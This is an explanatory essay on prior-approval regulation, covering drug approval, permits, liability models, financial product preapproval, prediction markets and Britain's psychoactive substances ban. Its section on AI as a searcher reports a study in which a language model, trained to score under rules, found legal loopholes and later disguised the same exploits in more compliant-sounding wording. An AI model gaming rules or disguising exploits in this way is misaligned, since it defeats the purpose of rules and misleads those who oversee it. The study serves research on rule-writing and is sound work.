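# Prior approval and licensing: rules that forbid an activity until it is approved

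## What it means to forbid by default

Under prior approval, or licensing, an activity is illegal until a public body allows it. Most law instead lets people and companies do whatever no rule forbids, and the state intervenes if harm follows. Legislatures have reversed that default for a limited number of activities, including selling medicines, building nuclear reactors and putting new airliners into service. Proposals to license advanced AI would add it to this list.

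American law applies both defaults to products regulated by a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can sell a new breakfast cereal without the FDA's approval, although the label must be truthful and the contents safe. If the same company develops a pill, the U.S. Code bars it from shipping the pill across state lines "unless an approval of an application" is in effect, and the application must include full reports of investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness. According to an FDA guide for consumers, the manufacturer runs the laboratory, animal and human tests, and the agency's experts evaluate the results.

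The drug rule is a forbid-by-default regime, which bans a whole class of activity and gives a named body the power to lift the ban, case by case or class by class. The regime needs both parts, because a ban that nobody can lift is a plain prohibition, and approval for products that anyone may sell anyway is only a quality mark. The approving body is usually an agency, but it can be a court or a legislature. The applicant, who can be a person, a company or another part of government, asks for approval and must supply the evidence. The regime counts as approval regulation when the applicant must run tests and the decision depends on their results, as with medicines but not with a fishing licence that a clerk issues for a fee.

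Every such regime also needs a scope boundary, the definition that decides which activities require approval. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) explains that prior approval is an exception to a general freedom to trade, so the law has to mark where the exception starts, and companies then spend heavily on lawyers and consultants to end up on the side they prefer. The boundary can run through a single product. A cereal needs no approval, but a new additive in it does, unless experts generally recognize that additive as safe. The approved set is everything people in the field may do, which includes whatever the approving body has approved and whatever the law exempts.

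### What changes with the default

American drug law reached its present form in two steps, a quarter of a century apart. The FDA official Smith recalled in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) that before 1938 a company could market a new drug without consulting any federal agency or getting its approval. The 1906 statute covered only adulterated and misbranded drugs already in distribution. While Congress was considering a stricter bill, a manufacturer sold the drug sulfanilamide in a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died before anyone could issue adequate warnings or get the product off the market. The 1938 act banned the distribution of any new drug until an application with adequate evidence of its safety took effect.

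That moved the burden of proof from the government to the company. Smith's figures suggest that this worked mostly without formal refusals. By the end of January 1956 the FDA had received 10,350 applications, of which 7,365 had taken effect. Of the remaining 3,000 or so, about 1,800 were incomplete, 600 concerned products that turned out not to be new drugs, and 100 were pending. Companies had withdrawn some 500 others, usually after the agency objected to the evidence of safety. A company that could not complete its case stayed under the ban, so officials did not have to prove that a doubtful drug was dangerous.

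Under the 1938 act, however, an application still took effect automatically unless the FDA issued an order against it, as the U.S. Supreme Court (1973) noted. Congress changed this in 1962. According to the FDA's account, the agency now had 180 days to evaluate an application, and the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. If the agency was too overworked or hesitant to act, the company could therefore sell the drug before 1962 but not afterwards. More generally, a company that may sell until someone stops it gains from every month an investigation takes. An applicant who must wait for approval loses from every month of delay, and so has a reason to hand over evidence quickly. Customers whom the product would have helped also lose from the delay.

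Prior approval also changes who pays for the evidence and when. Drug testing takes many years and costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, which the applicant pays. Larouche and Yu point out that finding out whether an invention is harmful costs something whatever the default. Prior approval puts that cost at the beginning. Without it, society learns from injuries, recalls and lawsuits, and part of the cost falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

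### A scale of regulatory forms

Several kinds of rule fall between a free market in cereal and a ban on unapproved pills. Liability after harm requires the least in advance. The law lets the activity proceed and makes whoever causes an accident compensate the victims. Usually the victim must show that the injurer was careless. For a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, the injurer must pay no matter how careful it was, a rule known as strict liability (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*).

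A notification rule requires a company to tell the regulator before it acts. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the maker of a new chemical had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days' notice. For the next forty years, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, the company could start selling after the 90 days if the EPA raised no objection, and it did not have to generate new safety data before it filed. An amendment in 2016 turned this into prior approval. The EPA (2016) called the change fundamental, because it now had to make an affirmative finding on the safety of each new chemical before it could be sold. Companies still filed a notice and the review period was still 90 days, but they could no longer start selling just because the EPA had not objected, the same change that was made for drugs in 1962.

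Under self-certification, a company declares that it meets the legal standard and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. American food ingredients are an extreme case. For nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without informing the FDA. The agency has proposed to make notice compulsory. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reported in October that ingredients that qualify as "generally recognized as safe" would still be exempt from premarket approval.

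Permits belong to the stricter half of the scale, where the law forbids an activity unless permission has been given. The fullest account of them is *The Permit Power Revisited*, by the American law professors Biber and Ruhl (2014). In reply to Richard Epstein, who had condemned the power to issue permits as an invitation to abuse, they argued that he had overlooked how much permits differ. In a condensed version, Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute otherwise prohibits, where the agency has discretion and a court can review its decision.

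An agency tailors a specific permit to one applicant after a full review. It issues a general permit in advance for a whole category of activity. *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, also by Biber and Ruhl and published in The Regulatory Review, gives examples of both. The US Army Corps of Engineers has issued blanket permits that let anyone fill wetlands in certain circumstances with no paperwork. The government ran a specific approval process for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, of the type that can involve thousands of pages of application material, months of review and public comment.

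Before an agency issues a general permit, it has to assess the likely harm of the whole category of activity and usually consult the public. Afterwards, the permit's users do little or nothing. With specific permits, nearly all the work comes later, as the agency handles each application. Biber and Ruhl point out that a general permit gives the agency more control than an exemption does, although the two can look much alike. The agency can attach conditions to a general permit, demand information under it, or pull out a particular project for closer scrutiny. It can do none of this with an activity that the law exempts.

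Their rule for choosing between the two depends on how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies from case to case. A general permit is enough when both are low, the agency should use specific permits when both are high, and mixed cases call for something in between, such as a notice of intent, which lets the user proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. The number of permits needed also matters. The EPA once estimated that six million sources of greenhouse gases might need permits under the Clean Air Act. It tried to defer the requirement for all but the largest sources, and industry challenged the deferral in court, partly in the hope that a duty to regulate every source would make the system unworkable.

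Some people who litigate over general permits think poorly of them. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept the theory but reply that agencies such as the Army Corps often abuse general permits in practice. Biber and Ruhl themselves concede that political resistance can turn general permits into a way to lower standards across the whole programme, and that an agency does not know who is using a permit if users have no duty to notify it.

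A regulator can require different levels of review for different products. The FDA does this for medical devices, according to risk. Makers of most of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors, don't have to notify the agency before selling them. Makers of dialysis equipment generally have to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, and makers of mechanical heart valves need full approval based on scientific evidence.

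### Choosing between liability and permission in advance

Prior approval is costly, so a legislature needs a reason to prefer it to the threat of a lawsuit. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations. The first is who knows more about the risk. Companies usually understand their own operations better than officials do, and liability leaves the decision with them. The second is whether the injurer could pay for the harm. The third is whether it would be sued at all, which is doubtful when the damage is hard to trace or spread thinly over many victims. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts become involved only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to deal with the careful and the careless alike. But when litigation does happen, estimates that Shavell cites put its administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar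 that victims receive.

A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had worked through the first three considerations mathematically. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimizes

*x + p(x)h*.

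But a company with assets *y*, which victims will sue with probability *q*, minimizes

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and the company responsible has $10 million and a 50% chance of being sued. The company then treats the accident as a $5 million loss, 0.5% of the actual harm, so it takes far too little care.

A regulator in the model can require care directly, so it does not matter whether the company could pay damages. But because the regulator cannot observe each company's *h*, it has to set one standard for all. That standard suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when assets or the chance of suit are low, or when companies are much alike. In a wide range of cases it is best to use both, with a standard somewhat looser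 than the regulator would set without liability, because the more dangerous companies will exceed it for fear of being sued. Once assets or the chance of suit are low enough, liability adds nothing.

The model supports regulation in advance, a broader category than prior approval that also includes published safety standards with inspections. Specific permits go further by making the applicant reveal facts about its own case, which should reduce the regulator's information disadvantage but does not eliminate it. Larouche and Yu observe that the inventor starts out with nearly all the relevant information, and that the authority begins learning only after the company has already spent time and money on the invention.

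Courts also make mistakes, which has led to a different argument for acting early. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage companies from entering a market or innovating. Companies may do more useful activity if the state gathers information about risk and sets a standard beforehand, and if complying with it reduces or removes their liability.

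Very large harm strengthens the case for requiring permission in advance. In the example above, raising the possible damage from $1 billion to $100 billion does not change the company's calculation, because it can lose no more than it owns. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a different reason. Under a permissive default, a product goes on sale, people notice the damage, and the state or the courts respond. That works tolerably when the damage starts small and is repairable, but it fails when the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. If tests cannot reveal the danger beforehand, however, a review causes delay without protecting anyone. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a useful drug is under review.

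### False approvals and false rejections

An approving body can therefore err by letting through something harmful (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying something beneficial (a false rejection). No default avoids both errors. Larouche and Yu describe prior approval as a policy of accepting some false rejections to prevent false approvals, and the permissive default as the opposite policy.

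The public notices false approvals far more than false rejections. A false approval, at least a dramatic one, has identifiable victims and a product to blame. The sulfanilamide deaths helped to produce the 1938 act, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, did the same for the 1962 amendments. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* attributes both laws to therapeutic disasters, although the United States had narrowly averted the later one. The victims of a false rejection look like any other patients with the same disease, so nobody can identify the people whom the unapproved drug would have saved. If a company drops a project early because it expects the review to cost too much, there may not even be an application to examine. Researchers have to estimate such losses statistically, as the economist Sam Peltzman did for American drugs in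 1973.

Harm from approved products can be just as hard to see when it is spread out. A standard estimate, now some 25 years old and extrapolated from American data, is that adverse drug reactions kill about 200,000 people a year in the European Union. Many of those deaths involve drugs that do more good than harm, so they are not evidence of that many false approvals, and few become scandals. Officials have most to fear from a concentrated disaster traceable to a decision they signed, so they have a reason to reject or delay more than the balance of benefit and harm would justify.

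## Why reversing the default closes gaps in the rules

If approving bodies tend to reject too much, some benefit has to make up for it. One candidate is that forbid-by-default regimes leave less room for loopholes, acts that comply with the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. The reasoning is easiest to see with sets. Let *H* be all the harmful acts and *P* the acts that a law prohibits. Under a permissive default, the loopholes are the harmful acts missing from the list:

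*H* ∖ *P*.

Under a forbid-by-default regime, people may do only what is in the approved set, *W*. The harmful acts that remain legal are those that the approving body let through:

*H* ∩ *W*.

An act that no legislator or official has considered is in neither *P* nor *W*, so the permissive law allows it and the forbid-by-default law bans it. The two defaults produce different results only because legislatures don't know every harmful act. A legislature that did could either ban all of those acts or approve everything else, and the same acts would be legal either way.

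### An invented example

If a ban lists 95 of 100 harmful acts, five gaps remain, and how much they matter depends on how well people search for them. If a searcher has a 2% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the chance of finding each gap is 61%, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.39⁵, or about 99%. A list can therefore hold up for decades and then fail, with its wording unchanged, because searchers have improved.

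In this example, an approval regime now replaces the ban. The approving body has cleared 2,000 acts, including two harmful ones it approved by mistake.

| | Ban on 95 listed acts | Approval of 2,000 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal acts | 9,905 | 2,000 |
| Harmful acts that are legal | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless acts that are illegal | 0 | 7,902 |

In this example, approval leaves fewer harmful acts legal than the ban does only because it leaves fewer acts of any kind legal. Officials do not judge each act better, since one approved act in 1,000 is harmful, compared with about one legal act in 2,000 under the ban. If the body kept approving acts with the same error rate, 5,000 approvals would include five harmful acts, and approval would lose its advantage.

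Reversing the default blocks 7,902 harmless acts to prevent three harmful ones, or 2,634 for each. If people eventually do everything that is legal, the switch is worthwhile only when the average harmful act does more than 2,634 times as much damage as the average blocked harmless act would have done good. It would be absurd to assume this about breakfast cereal, but fairly ordinary to assume it about nuclear reactors. The actual loss is probably smaller, since people apply first for permission to do the things they value most.

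People may not find all five gaps, but nobody has to search for an act that the body approved by mistake, because an applicant has already asked to do it. If we count both mistaken approvals as certain to cause harm, the ban does better against the weak searcher, who finds 0.1 gaps on average, and approval does better against the strong searcher, who finds about three. On these numbers, the case for reversing the default depends on someone being good at finding loopholes.

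The argument for prior approval also becomes stronger when the world changes quickly. Suppose a new technology adds 1,000 possible acts, ten of them harmful. The ban has 15 gaps until the legislature amends it. The approval regime still has two, although another 990 harmless acts are forbidden until approved.

### AI as a searcher

The 61% figure comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether training a language model to score well under a set of rules teaches it to get around them. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, together called SocioHack. For 32 of them, they took real regulations on matters such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and removed the fixes that authorities had later made to close loopholes. Another 20 had loopholes that the researchers planted in realistic settings, and the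 last 20 moved those same loopholes into invented worlds.

In each round, the model received the rules and the scoring scheme, with no instruction to look for loopholes, and wrote a batch of plans in ordinary prose. A second model, acting as the simulator, translated each plan into actions from a menu that the first model could not see, worked out the consequences and gave a score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules for the next round to close it. Plans that violated an existing patch scored zero, and plans that beat the previous best scored highest. Training then adjusted the model towards the plans that had scored well.

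On average, the trained model's strategies matched 61.25% of the fixes that had been removed from the 32 historical systems (recall). Of the strategies it found there, 90.85% matched a real fix (precision). In the airline system, which rewarded a traveller for arriving cheaply, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments on file. It used hidden-city ticketing, where a passenger books a connecting flight and leaves at the layover. Under the plan, the traveller would carry only hand luggage and keep frequent-flyer accounts away from such bookings.

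Training contributed less to this than one might expect. Given as many attempts, the untrained model recovered 53.75% of the historical fixes, and it did better than the trained model in the invented worlds (60.60% against 52.10%). The historical loopholes are publicly documented, so the model may have read about some of them, but that can't fully explain how it found half of those planted in invented worlds. Recall also isn't quite the probability used in the example above. If gaps are much harder to find in some rule systems than in others, the chance of finding at least one in a given system could be well below 99%.

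Patches did not stop the model from finding new loopholes. When Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs from 10 rounds to 100, the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Scores peaked early in four of the five runs and then declined, so the patches did make exploitation less rewarding. But the number of loopholes kept growing, and later plans often kept the old mechanism while sounding more compliant. Many patches had banned the visible form of a trick but not the mechanism behind it. Larger penalties did not help much either, because a penalty does not deter a plan that never triggers it. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still recovered most of the historical ones.

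All the scores came from another AI model, Gemini-3-flash, which also judged whether a strategy matched a historical fix. Its matching seems reliable enough, since it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, while two human annotators working separately agreed with each other on 83. The simulated world is a bigger limitation, because no plan had to get past a suspicious inspector or a judge willing to ask what the rule was for. The researchers describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. They did not test human review, monitoring, or the strongest commercial models, which may well search better.

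The experiment also did not test forbid-by-default rules. Its patches added to a list of prohibitions, so it supports only half of the set argument, that adding to *P* may never empty *H* ∖ *P*. It doesn't show whether a model could get harmful acts into *W* as easily, but one of the historical systems suggests this is a risk. That system reproduced American law on generic drugs, and the first loophole the model found in it was in an approval procedure. The loophole had let brand-name companies delay a competitor's approval repeatedly, for 30 months at a time, until Congress closed it in 2003.

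### Other ways to close a gap

Legislatures have two older remedies for loopholes. They can draft more carefully and amend the law whenever someone finds a gap, but this is slow, and each amendment gives people new wording to work around. They can also adopt a broad standard, such as the tax rules that let a court disregard a transaction with no real purpose except avoiding tax. A broad standard covers schemes that nobody foresaw, so it is the closest rival to prior approval. But courts apply it one case at a time and only after people have acted, and the activity often continues while the case is heard. That is tolerable while schemes are rare and expensive to devise. If AI makes them cheap to devise, there may be more than courts can hear.

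Restrictive licensing is among the most effective ways to reduce loopholes because it limits companies to a short list of lawful ways to act, and a company needs many to choose from to engage in creative compliance. But companies need the same freedom to develop better products, so a legislature that reduces loopholes this way has to accept less autonomy for everyone in the field.

Regulators could also use AI to write better lists. Liu and colleagues suggest running this type of search on a draft law before it takes effect, with human experts checking what it finds. In the invented example, a drafter with a 61% chance of finding each of the five gaps would close about three and leave two. That matches the approval regime's result without blocking any harmless acts, which is a serious argument for keeping the permissive default. But the argument assumes that the drafter searches as well as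 everyone who comes later. The drafter has to stop when the law passes, but people subject to it can keep searching with newer models for as long as it is in force. Better drafting also does not address acts that become possible only after the law passes.

### Approval for financial products

Finance is a useful test of the argument because evasion was one of the main complaints about financial regulation. Banks must fund part of their business with their shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses. Posner and Weyl (2012), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, argued that banks game these capital rules with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks also packaged debts into securities that met the criteria for a top credit rating but were less safe than the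 rating implied.

Posner and Weyl would forbid the sale of any new financial product until an agency modelled on the FDA had approved it. The agency would mainly consider whether people were likely to use the product more for hedging, which reduces a risk they already face, or for speculation, which exposes them to a new one. For example, a farmer who sells next autumn's wheat at a fixed price is hedging, while two people with no connection to wheat who sign the same contract are speculating.

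A similar scheme in Omarova's *From Reaction to Prevention* would allow a product only if it serves a real economic purpose beyond speculation or getting around regulation, the firm can manage the risks, and the product does not endanger the financial system. The scheme is aimed mainly at the pace of invention. Dealers earn most from a product while it is new, so they keep introducing new ones whether or not customers need them, and the resulting complexity defeats regulators' oversight. The industry therefore keeps adding to *H* ∖ *P* faster than anyone can add to *P*.

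The economist John Cochrane called Posner and Weyl's plan a terrible idea. He argued that drug regulators can run a clinical trial to find out whether a drug works, but after 400 years of trading in shares and options there is still no consensus on which trades are hedging and which are speculation. He also objected that an approving body could not stop evasion. If bank regulators and tax authorities often need ten years or more to work out how a product gets around their rules, a panel of experts has no hope of foreseeing it. He considered this an airtight proof that the plan could not work.

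The objection is not quite conclusive, because the burden of proof would fall on the applicant, as it does with drugs. A doubtful product could therefore stay off the market even if the agency never worked out how people might abuse it. The objection is much stronger for products with both honest and dishonest uses. Cochrane's example is the junk bond, a high-risk corporate bond that Posner and Weyl praise for opening up finance to small firms. In the 1980s, American savings and loan associations, whose rules let them buy bonds but not shares, used junk bonds to take on risks much like those of shares. An applicant could have truthfully proved the honest use. The agency would then have had to choose between refusing a useful product on suspicion and approving a product that also allowed evasion.

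Posner and Weyl think their proposed agency would probably have rejected share options, currency swaps and interest-rate swaps when these were new. They would leave all of them legal today because markets and regulators have since adapted, and they accept that the value of the information in option prices may now outweigh the remaining harm.

Pielke (2012), in *Why Regulation of Financial Innovation Cannot Follow an FDA Model*, endorsed a different objection, published in The Economist, that new products seldom cause the damage. On this view, problems develop when a product changes and spreads until it threatens the whole system, and this can be observed only in the market. An act can therefore be harmless when the agency adds it to *W* and become part of *H* later. Both proposals partly allow for this. Omarova would make firms report changes in how customers use an approved product, and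 Posner and Weyl would let the agency approve a product provisionally and review the decision once it had data. Pielke also wants monitoring, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a product should need permission before monitoring starts.

### Futures contracts after 2000

Until 2000, American futures exchanges needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list a new futures contract, which is a standardized agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the exchange had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to include having an economic purpose, so it asked whether people could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally.

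Congress abolished the requirement in 2000. Since then, exchanges have been able to list a new contract without review by certifying that it complies with the law. In 2010, Congress let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In ten years, the law went from permitting only approved contracts to listing the kinds that the agency may prohibit.

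Prediction markets have tested that list. They sell event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a named event happens and nothing if it does not. One of them, Kalshi, certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC barred them, partly because it considered staking money on an election to be gaming. In 2024 a federal court overruled the agency, holding that a contract "involves" gaming only if the underlying event does, and that these contracts involved elections and politics. It is debatable whether Kalshi found a loophole or read the statute correctly, but the case depended on how broadly the court read one verb in a list of prohibitions. When the CFTC applied a version of the pre-2000 economic test to the same contracts, it found that they failed.

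Self-certification also lets trading continue while officials decide whether to allow it. In January 2025 the CFTC began a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime. The exchange refused, and the agency never acted against the contracts. Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of the trading on Kalshi. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts total trading on registered prediction markets in 2025 at more than $25 billion.

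Self-certification made this growth possible but doesn't fully explain it, since the rule had been in force for two decades before the surge began. The political climate also changed. Under new leadership, the CFTC dropped its appeal in the Kalshi case in 2025, and it has since argued in court that states have no authority over these markets. It now believes that event contracts produce useful information and let businesses hedge risks that no other instrument covers. An agency with those views might have approved many of the contracts under the old rule too.

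In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to define gaming so that it includes sports but not elections. Even so, the agency would look favourably on contracts about who wins a match, and unfavourably on contracts about injuries or single plays. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that exchanges could still list a contract before the agency finally determined that it was contrary to the public interest.

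### What is true by construction

It is tempting to say that a forbid-by-default regime closes loopholes by construction, as a matter of logic. For gaps in a list of prohibitions this is correct, because the regime has no such list and nobody can find an act that is missing from it. But the set argument assumed that the regime covers every possible act. Real regimes cover a class of acts, *S*, which the scope boundary defines, and outside *S* the permissive default still applies. The harmful acts that remain legal are therefore

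(*H* ∖ *S*) ∪ (*H* ∩ *W*),

meaning those outside the regime's scope together with those it has approved. The first part has the same form as the original formula for loopholes, with *S* in place of *P*, so the drafting problem returns at the boundary. It should be easier there. *P* has to pick out the harmful acts fairly precisely or it will ban harmless ones for good, whereas *S* can be as broad as "all new drugs", since the approving body can release the harmless ones later.

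Even a class as broad as "financial product" has proved hard to define. Posner and Weyl call defining it possibly their most difficult problem, and Omarova thinks the whole scheme's feasibility may depend on it. If a bank changes one term of an approved contract, someone has to decide whether the result is a new product. *The Possibilities and Practicalities of Financial Product Preapproval*, by the law professor Hilary Allen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes a catalogue that would classify products as biologists classify living things, from kingdom down to species. The species would have to be broad enough that not every deal needs its own review, but narrow enough that altered products don't pass as old ones.

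Posner and Weyl would also exempt everything already on the market because they think reviewing it all would be too difficult. The exemption would cover naked credit default swaps, which they regard as a prime example of a harmful product. These swaps pay out when a borrower defaults, even if the holder never lent that borrower anything. Posner and Weyl also concede that two parties could write a private, one-off contract that does the same job as a banned product, which is one of several ways around an approval requirement. Cochrane observes that new financial products usually start out as private deals like this.

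An approval that doesn't limit how a product is used can also create a gap, because it allows uses the agency didn't foresee. Life insurance would pass almost any test of social value, yet Wal-Mart and other American companies have bought it on the lives of their employees to obtain tax advantages. An agency can reduce this problem by attaching conditions to its approval. Posner and Weyl would sometimes restrict a product to buyers with an "insurable interest", meaning people who would lose something if the event in question happened.

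Finally, the formulas describe what is legal, but people also break the law. An act that nobody foresaw is banned from the start, but someone still has to notice it and prove that the ban covers it. That task fell to the authorities in Britain and New Zealand when those countries banned new recreational drugs by default. Enforcement is easier in finance, because financial contracts depend on the courts. Posner and Weyl would make unapproved products unenforceable, so anyone who sold one would have to trust the customer to pay. A regulator cannot use this method against an activity that needs nothing from the courts, such as running software on a privately owned computer.

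## What happened when Britain and New Zealand banned new drugs by default

Britain and New Zealand banned new recreational drugs by default because sellers kept coming up with drugs that the law did not yet forbid. Their laws are the closest thing to a real test of the claim that banning a whole class of activity leaves fewer loopholes, because skilled, well-paid people were already looking for gaps when the rules changed.

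### Legal highs

The older drug laws in both countries relied mainly on lists of controlled substances. A chemist could slightly alter a listed molecule so that it no longer matched the list but affected the brain in much the same way, and shops could sell the result as a "legal high" until the government listed it too. These products reached corner shops and liquor stores in New Zealand in the early 2000s. Many of the early ones were party pills, but the most popular later was synthetic cannabis, which is plant material treated with a man-made chemical that acts on the same brain receptors as cannabis.

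Officials could not list the drugs fast enough. According to the Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018), New Zealand could take two years to list a drug after its expert committee recommended it. A faster procedure for temporary bans, introduced in 2011, covered 22 compounds in two years, but 200 to 300 substances were still unregulated by 2013. Redesigning drugs to avoid the bans was also very profitable. The Ministry of Health's *Amendment to the Psychoactive Substance Act 2013* (2014) estimated that a kilogram of active ingredient cost NZ$1,500 to NZ$2,000 to import and was enough for about 10,000 packets. At around NZ$20 each, those packets would sell for about NZ$200,000.

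Banning drugs one at a time may have left the more dangerous ones on sale. Ross Bell, who ran the New Zealand Drug Foundation, told the journalist Brown (2014) that an early synthetic cannabis product had been sold for years with no reports of harm before it was banned. In Bell's view, the successive bans removed the mild products and left the bad ones. This is an advocate's recollection, but his explanation is plausible, because a seller could replace a banned drug with any unlisted one, even if it was no safer.

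### Britain's blanket ban

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on 26 May 2016. It made it a crime to produce, supply, import or export any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if people are meant to consume it for that effect. The Act exempts medicines, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which bans drugs by listing them. Possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody. Sellers cannot apply to have a product approved, so the Act is closer to a prohibition with exemptions than to drug licensing.

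The government had to review the law within 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the periods before and after the ban, using household surveys, police returns, laboratory tests and other people's interviews with drug users. It had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once. The government also moved the most common type of synthetic cannabis onto the older list in December 2016, seven months after the ban began, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two laws. The main survey covered households, so it missed prisoners and most homeless people, who were among the heaviest users.

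There is still strong evidence that open sale fell. Six months after the ban, police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which specialize in drug paraphernalia, had closed and that 332 retailers no longer sold the drugs. Many had stopped early. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had shut before the police could deliver a warning letter. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 websites selling from Britain, and 85 of them closed, dropped the products or moved elsewhere in the EU in response to the ban. By August 2017 only three of the other 19 were still active. The ban wasn't the only cause, since the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland had used other powers to shut down most of the retail trade there before it began.

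The figures for use and harm are more mixed. In the table, "new drugs" means those covered by the ban, although survey respondents may have included a few that the older law already controlled.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who used new drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| The same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% (2015/16) | 1.2% (2016/17) |
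| Prisoners who had used new drugs while in prison, Scotland | 11% (2015) | 18% (2017) |
| Deaths involving new drugs, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving new drugs, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |

The fall among adults amounts to about 100,000 people, most of them under 25, and use stayed at the lower level the following year. Reported use fell from 7.7% to 4.2% among people who also took other illegal drugs, but did not fall among those who took no others. This suggests that people had not simply become less willing to admit to using something that was now illegal to sell, which should have reduced reported use in both groups. The Home Office concluded that lower availability and higher prices were more likely causes than respect for the law. A Scottish drugs charity reported that the price of a gram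 of synthetic cannabis had risen from £7 to £12 over three years, and that of a gram of stimulants from £10 to £30.

People who kept using the drugs found other sellers. Researchers in Manchester saw dealers appear near the former head shops almost as soon as the ban took effect, and elsewhere heroin and crack dealers started selling synthetic cannabis too. They sold it in plain bags instead of branded packets, so buyers had even less idea what they were taking. Shops are easy to close because they have an address and a business to lose, but dealers who already risk years in prison for selling heroin have much less to fear from another ban.

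That may also explain why prisons saw no improvement. They had never had an open trade to shut down, and the Act made possession there a crime without making smuggling any harder. In Scotland, use of these drugs in prison rose even though fewer prisoners had used them before they arrived. In England and Wales, random tests from late 2016 to early 2018 usually detected new drugs more often than all other drugs combined.

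There were too few deaths in England and Wales to establish a trend. The rise in Scotland was large enough to take seriously, and nearly all of it involved etizolam, a sedative that the 2016 Act covered throughout the ban's first year. Most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin or methadone, so the figures don't show that the ban caused the deaths. But the Scottish rise does show that a drug can spread quickly among people who buy from dealers even when supplying it is illegal from the outset.

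### Why new drugs kept appearing

One aim of the ban was to end what ministers called a game of cat and mouse. If every psychoactive substance is illegal to sell, a chemist gains nothing by inventing one that is not on a list of banned drugs. The Home Office concluded that the ban had apparently not achieved this aim. Its early warning system identified eight drugs new to Britain in 2016/17, as many as in the year before and twice as many as in each of the two years before that.

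The review suggests two main reasons. First, the older law was still in force, with heavier penalties, so people selling a new molecule could still expect a lighter sentence than if they sold a listed drug, even though both sales were now illegal. In 2017 the average prison sentence for possessing a drug with intent to supply it was 10 months under the new Act. For producing, supplying or intending to supply a drug on the older list, the average ranged from 15 months in the lowest class to 45 months in the highest. Second, the market is global. Chemists who supply several countries still have a reason to design around other governments' lists, and some of what they design ends up in Britain. The review also mentions the possibility that some customers want to try something new.

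Parliament could remove the first incentive by making the penalties equal, although it would then punish selling a mild drug as severely as selling a dangerous one. No single country can remove the second incentive. The evidence that makers kept redesigning drugs is weak, since it rests on a handful of new drugs a year and a changing set of samples. A Welsh testing service found 73 different new drugs in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before, so the range on sale may have narrowed even as new ones kept arriving. The drugs that remained tended to be stronger, although potency was rising in other countries too.

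### What prosecutors still had to prove

Defendants soon challenged the Act's scope. Several who had sold nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which doctors use as an anaesthetic, argued that it was exempt as a medicine. In *R v Chapman* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that courts must decide this case by case, but that the exemption does not cover canisters that were meant purely for recreation and not made for medical use. In *R v Rochester* (2018) it held that the gas can produce a psychoactive effect and so falls within the Act. Other defendants argued in the Crown Court that laboratory tests were not enough to show that synthetic cannabis is psychoactive, and they lost. The broad definition therefore held up better in court than the list of prohibited event contracts did in the Kalshi case.

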